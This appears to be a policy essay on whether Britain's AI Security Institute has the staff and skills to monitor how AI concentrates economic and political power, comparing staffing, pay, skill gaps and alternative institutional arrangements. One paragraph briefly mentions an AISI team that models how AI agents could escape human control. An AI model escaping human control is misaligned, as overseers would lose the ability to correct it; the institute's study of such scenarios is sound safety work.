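The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, according to its website, which gives no total headcount. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, whose members have worked in the prime minister's office, national security and startups. A typical vacancy, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* in its model transparency team, closed in June 2026. The American centre is much smaller and has lost staff, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

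AISI pays its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, which combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance". At the top level the allowance is £76,230, more than the base salary of £68,770. A forensic accountant on the base salary alone would earn roughly half as much as an engineer of the same rank, so AISI would have to count accountants and lawyers as technical staff or struggle to hire good ones.

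The team closest to monitoring power at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is Strategic Awareness. According to *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a 2025 job notice, the team's work includes tracking "key indicators and warning signals" and briefing senior decision makers. AISI wanted people who knew some of a long list of subjects, including the compute supply chain, the adoption of AI in practice, geopolitics and AI outside the West. The methods it listed include forecasting, surveys and national security indicators. But the team studies where AI is heading and what effects it will have, which is a different question from who gains control through it. The notice describes the people AISI hoped to find, and those it hired may know less about some of these subjects.

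Another new team models how AI agents could escape human control. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a notice from early 2026, asks for people who can break such a scenario into steps, state the assumptions behind each, and tell the testers which experiment would be most informative. The same people could also write a scenario in which a person escapes control. For example, a president's office might first obtain a model, then connect it to phone records, then dismiss the official who objects. A monitor could look for evidence of each step in contracts, database permissions and personnel records.

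AISI's leadership changed a good deal in 2026, which matters because measuring the concentration of AI power has to continue for years. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now run the institute in place of the interim director, Adam Beaumont, and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) about companies' internal models. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. In September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

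### The professions other bodies use

The CMA's cloud investigation needed economists to define the market and accountants to analyse the largest companies' profits. It also needed lawyers to handle the compulsory information requests and the rules on who could see the answers, and data staff to combine 11 companies' revenue figures with outside estimates. GAO's technology auditors are used to auditing reluctant agencies.

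Epoch AI's estimators have no legal powers. Their method is the closest to an evaluator's, because they turn partial evidence into a range and publish the calculation. But they also have to interpret documents, for example to decide whether Nvidia's phrase "large cloud service providers" includes Oracle.

Some of the work needs patience more than rare skill. Volunteers did some of the searching for Feldstein's index of AI surveillance and the *Atlas of Surveillance*.

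A monitor would often need people from several professions to answer one question. In the earlier example, a cloud company reports leasing 100,000 chips to a developer that reports renting 60,000. An investigator with satellite images could check whether the building has enough cooling for 100,000. An accountant would ask whether the whole lease has started, because the developer may have signed for 40,000 chips that the cloud company has not yet installed. A lawyer would advise whether the institute could demand the contract, and an economist would work out how easily the developer could rent the same capacity elsewhere. An AISI engineer could then estimate how much more the developer could do with 100,000 chips than with 60,000.

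### What AISI has and lacks

The table marks a skill as held if AISI has published work that depends on it, partly held if its notices or published work cover some of the necessary knowledge, and missing if neither does.

| Task | Skill | At AISI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define markets, judge whether customers can switch | Industrial economists | Missing | Notices mention labour markets but not competition |
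| Trace ownership, leases and profits | Forensic accountants | Missing | No mention in notices or published work |
| Work out what ministries and police forces have bought | Procurement analysts | Missing | No published work on government contracts |
| Locate data centres and find out who uses them | Investigators who use public records and satellite images | Partly held | Study of 177,436 public AI tools; notice mentions the compute supply chain |
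| Establish who can refuse an order | Specialists in particular political systems | Partly held | Notice mentions AI outside the West, but not courts or police |
| Ask people how they use AI or how it affects them | Survey methodologists | Held | Surveys of 2,028 people and of nearly 2,500 voters |
| Obtain, hold and publish confidential records | Information lawyers | Missing | No mention in notices |

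The "missing" marks are the least certain. A researcher AISI hired as a forecaster may once have been an accountant, and AISI's ministry has lawyers and economists who could help. The marks also don't show how many people AISI would need. One good survey methodologist can design a survey for all of Britain, but an expert on the Chinese police would be little help in studying the Kenyan police.

The American centre would probably score about the same, but somewhat higher on political knowledge. Its tests of whether Chinese models repeat party narratives required someone to decide what those narratives were. But that knowledge concerns a foreign government, and a monitor would also need someone who knew how orders pass from the White House to a federal agency.

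### Habits that would carry over

AISI publishes a margin of error with its scores, and a monitor should do the same. But the largest errors in records of power would come from people who don't report, and an evaluator's usual statistics don't account for these errors. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 police forces report an average of 1,000 face searches each, while the 40 that refuse to report average 5,000. The true average is 2,600. If the monitor redrew the 60 reports at random a thousand times, as AISI does with its tasks, it would get a narrow range around 1,000. Survey methodologists routinely deal with missing answers, so they could help AISI's statisticians.

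Repeating a measurement in the same form matters as much for registers as for tests. AISI kept its token limit on narrow cyber tasks for this reason. The American inventory of government AI uses became somewhat less useful when its categories changed between 2024 and 2025. A monitor that had to change a definition could publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year.

Evaluators also know that a score means little without a baseline. AISI times human experts on some of its cyber tasks, and a monitor would similarly need to know what an agency could do before it had AI, such as how many phone records its staff read or tax returns they checked in a week. Someone has to collect these figures before the system arrives, because nobody can time the staff once the agency has replaced them.

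AISI's red teams, who pose as attackers to test safeguards, could search a draft reporting law for loopholes before it took effect. They expect people to look for a way round every rule, as companies would certainly do with this one. For example, if the law covered leases of more than 50,000 chips, a developer could rent 120,000 through three subsidiaries, each leasing 40,000, and report nothing.

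The institutes are also used to keeping secrets. AISI handles unreleased models and the details of dangerous tasks, and it required security clearance for the Strategic Awareness post. It would have to guard a cloud company's customer list just as carefully, but from ministers as well as hackers.

### Habits that could mislead

Evaluators prefer questions they can score, and even with AI systems this can hide what matters. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so they miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

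Measures of power can also be accurate but misleading. A ministry could truthfully report that people can appeal against its AI system's decisions, even if nobody has ever won an appeal. Counting successful appeals would be better. But finding out whether the officials who hear them feel free to overrule the system would take interviews and some knowledge of the ministry, and the answer would not fit in a score. An institute that reported mainly what it could count would probably cover chips in detail but say little about whether officials fear losing their jobs.

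The other risky habit is relying on the cooperation of the company being studied. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP in March, Narayan (2026) described AISI's work as close collaboration with leading developers, which lets the two sides share information and reduce risks. This suits model testing, because AISI and the developer both want to find the faults. But AP notes that AI companies can limit the access of the private evaluation firms they hire, and can dispense with their evaluations. Staff who hope to be invited to test the next model have a reason to avoid awkward questions about the company's customers.

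Many of AISI's senior people have worked for the companies they test. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and AISI's website says its scientific leaders have experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience helps them examine models. But if they had to judge OpenAI's market power, AISI would need conflict-of-interest rules like those a competition authority applies to its case teams.

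### What a 2023 review proposed, and what has changed

Discussion of how to divide this work between bodies predates AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), published four months before the Bletchley Park summit, reviewed ways for the British government to monitor AI and concluded that the government lacked the tools to do so. The review builds on Whittlestone and Clark's proposal and defines measurement as collecting information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so continually and in a common format.

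It lists five kinds of things that a government could measure:

- inputs, such as data, chips and energy
- basic facts about a system, including who developed it, who deploys it and where they are
- the processes behind it, such as tests and oversight committees
- its direct results, such as the number of users, revenue and accidents
- its side effects, such as pollution, lost privacy and lost skills

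The institutes have made the most progress on testing. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that developers chose which benchmark results to publish, that test questions could leak into training data, and that outsiders often could not reproduce a score. AISI now writes private tasks, repeats each test, and publishes Inspect, its evaluation software, for others to use.

Progress on the other categories has mostly come from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates the compute that the review wanted government to track, and companies still hold most of the data on each model's users and revenue. The review suggested starting at once with small pilot projects, including one to collect figures on total compute use and another to ask leading laboratories to tell the government when they began a large training run. The nearest equivalent, the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, never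 took effect. In Britain, AISI often sees a model before its release, but the company's own staff may have started using it months earlier.

The review also warned against leaving the job to outsiders, because companies decide what to disclose and a government that relies on those disclosures may get a skewed picture. Its example was OpenAI's refusal to publish the size or training compute of GPT-4. But the review argued against central government collecting everything, because regulators know their own sectors and would supply the context needed to interpret national figures. For large general-purpose models, however, it suggested a central body with links to the regulators, because a dozen regulators might otherwise each examine the same model and make conflicting demands of its developer.

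### Hiring the missing staff

The simplest arrangement would be for AISI to hire the missing specialists itself. If it paid them £95,000 each, the top of its second-lowest technical pay level, each would cost about £107,000 a year, including a pension contribution of 28.97% of the £42,495 base salary at that level. Thirty specialists would therefore cost about £3.2 million a year, before payroll taxes, offices and data. That is about 5% of AISI's £66 million budget but would take around 40% of the American centre's.

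AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would invest a further £120 million in AISI. Recruiting staff would be harder than paying them. Security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level can require ten. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical posts, but non-technical posts are subject to civil service nationality rules. If it classed a post for an expert on Belarusian politics as non-technical, it might be unable to hire a Belarusian.

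The new staff would also compete with model testing for managers' attention. At the end of November, 10 Downing Street announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. With these commitments to meet, managers could easily put off the work of a small group of accountants. All 30 would still work for a ministry, which would make it difficult for them to publish criticism of other ministries.

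### Leaving each series with the body that knows it

Existing bodies could instead each keep one set of figures while the institute supplies the capability data. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes this kind of division for the related question of when governments could share the profits of automation widely.

| What to measure | Who would measure it |
|---|---|
| AI's productivity on tasks it can automate, and the share of tasks it can automate | Statistical agencies with independent evaluators |
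| The share of AI profits that reaches the public | Tax and finance authorities |
| Market concentration and customers' response to prices | Competition authorities |
| How much AI raises workers' output | Labour agencies |
| The cost of running AI and complying with rules | Infrastructure and sector regulators |

Every body would publish its methods and margins of error, and show how results differ between sectors. Nayebi's model explains why the figures need to be read together. Let γ be how productive AI is on automatable tasks, compared with automation before AI. The model calculates the level γ* at which AI profits could fund a payment to the public worth 11% of GDP:

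γ* = C × Θ^(−σ)

Θ is the share of AI profits that the public captures through taxes, royalties or ownership. C covers other influences, such as running costs, and σ, which Nayebi sets at 0.66, measures how easily one task can replace another. If the public captures 14.5% of AI profits, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If it captures a third, about 3.2 times is enough. An evaluator who found that this multiple, γ, had reached 4 would need the tax authority's figure for Θ to say whether the payment was affordable.

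The numbers depend on rough assumptions, including that running AI takes 60% of the proceeds, and Nayebi does not present them as a forecast. Nayebi treats tests of how long a task AI can complete as early signs of its economic productivity, but a rising score does not give γ directly. He would estimate γ from a fixed set of tasks in each sector.

This arrangement needs few new staff, because the CMA already employs economists and the tax authority employs accountants. The institute could also teach these staff about AI. A course that Wallich and a colleague developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

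Its main drawback is that the bodies would have to coordinate. If the competition authority's compute figures were nine months older than the institute's test results, world capacity would have grown about 2.4-fold in between, at the rate Epoch AI estimates. Legal limits on sharing data would often prevent the bodies from settling disagreements by comparing records. The institute could also become a bottleneck, as the Business and Trade Committee found when it tried to meet AISI in the summer of 2026.

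Nayebi's division also has nobody responsible for political concentration. A tax authority can report the government's share of AI profits, but none of the five sets of figures would show which office controls a police database. Britain could ask its data protection regulator to count face searches and its auditors to examine the ministries. The security agencies would still be largely outside the reach of both, as they are now.

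### An outside body that combines the figures

A university, a charity or a body that answers to parliament could collect the published figures and add its own research. Kim and colleagues propose something like this for their index, with experts from several sectors. An outside body could report on ministers without their permission, and anyone could check a calculation that used only public data.

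However, it would have no access to confidential contracts, and its work might stop when the money ran out. Feldstein's surveillance index was last updated in 2022. AISI has more than £15 million for research grants and could fund such a body, but the body would then depend on part of the government it was measuring.

Combining the figures into one number would also hide some important changes. If a country's economic concentration fell from 40 to 30 on some scale while its political concentration rose from 40 to 50, an index that weighted them equally would stay at 40. The outside body would do better to publish the two separately and identify which figures came from people with a reason to skew them.

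An auditor that reports to the legislature would avoid some of these problems, because it can be independent of ministers and still have a legal right to their records. GAO already has both, and in Britain the National Audit Office (NAO) audits government departments on Parliament's behalf. The NAO checks whether departments spend money well, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of their policies. It could therefore probably examine an AI system's cost and performance more easily than whether a minister should control the system. It would also need engineers who could test the system, and AISI could lend them.
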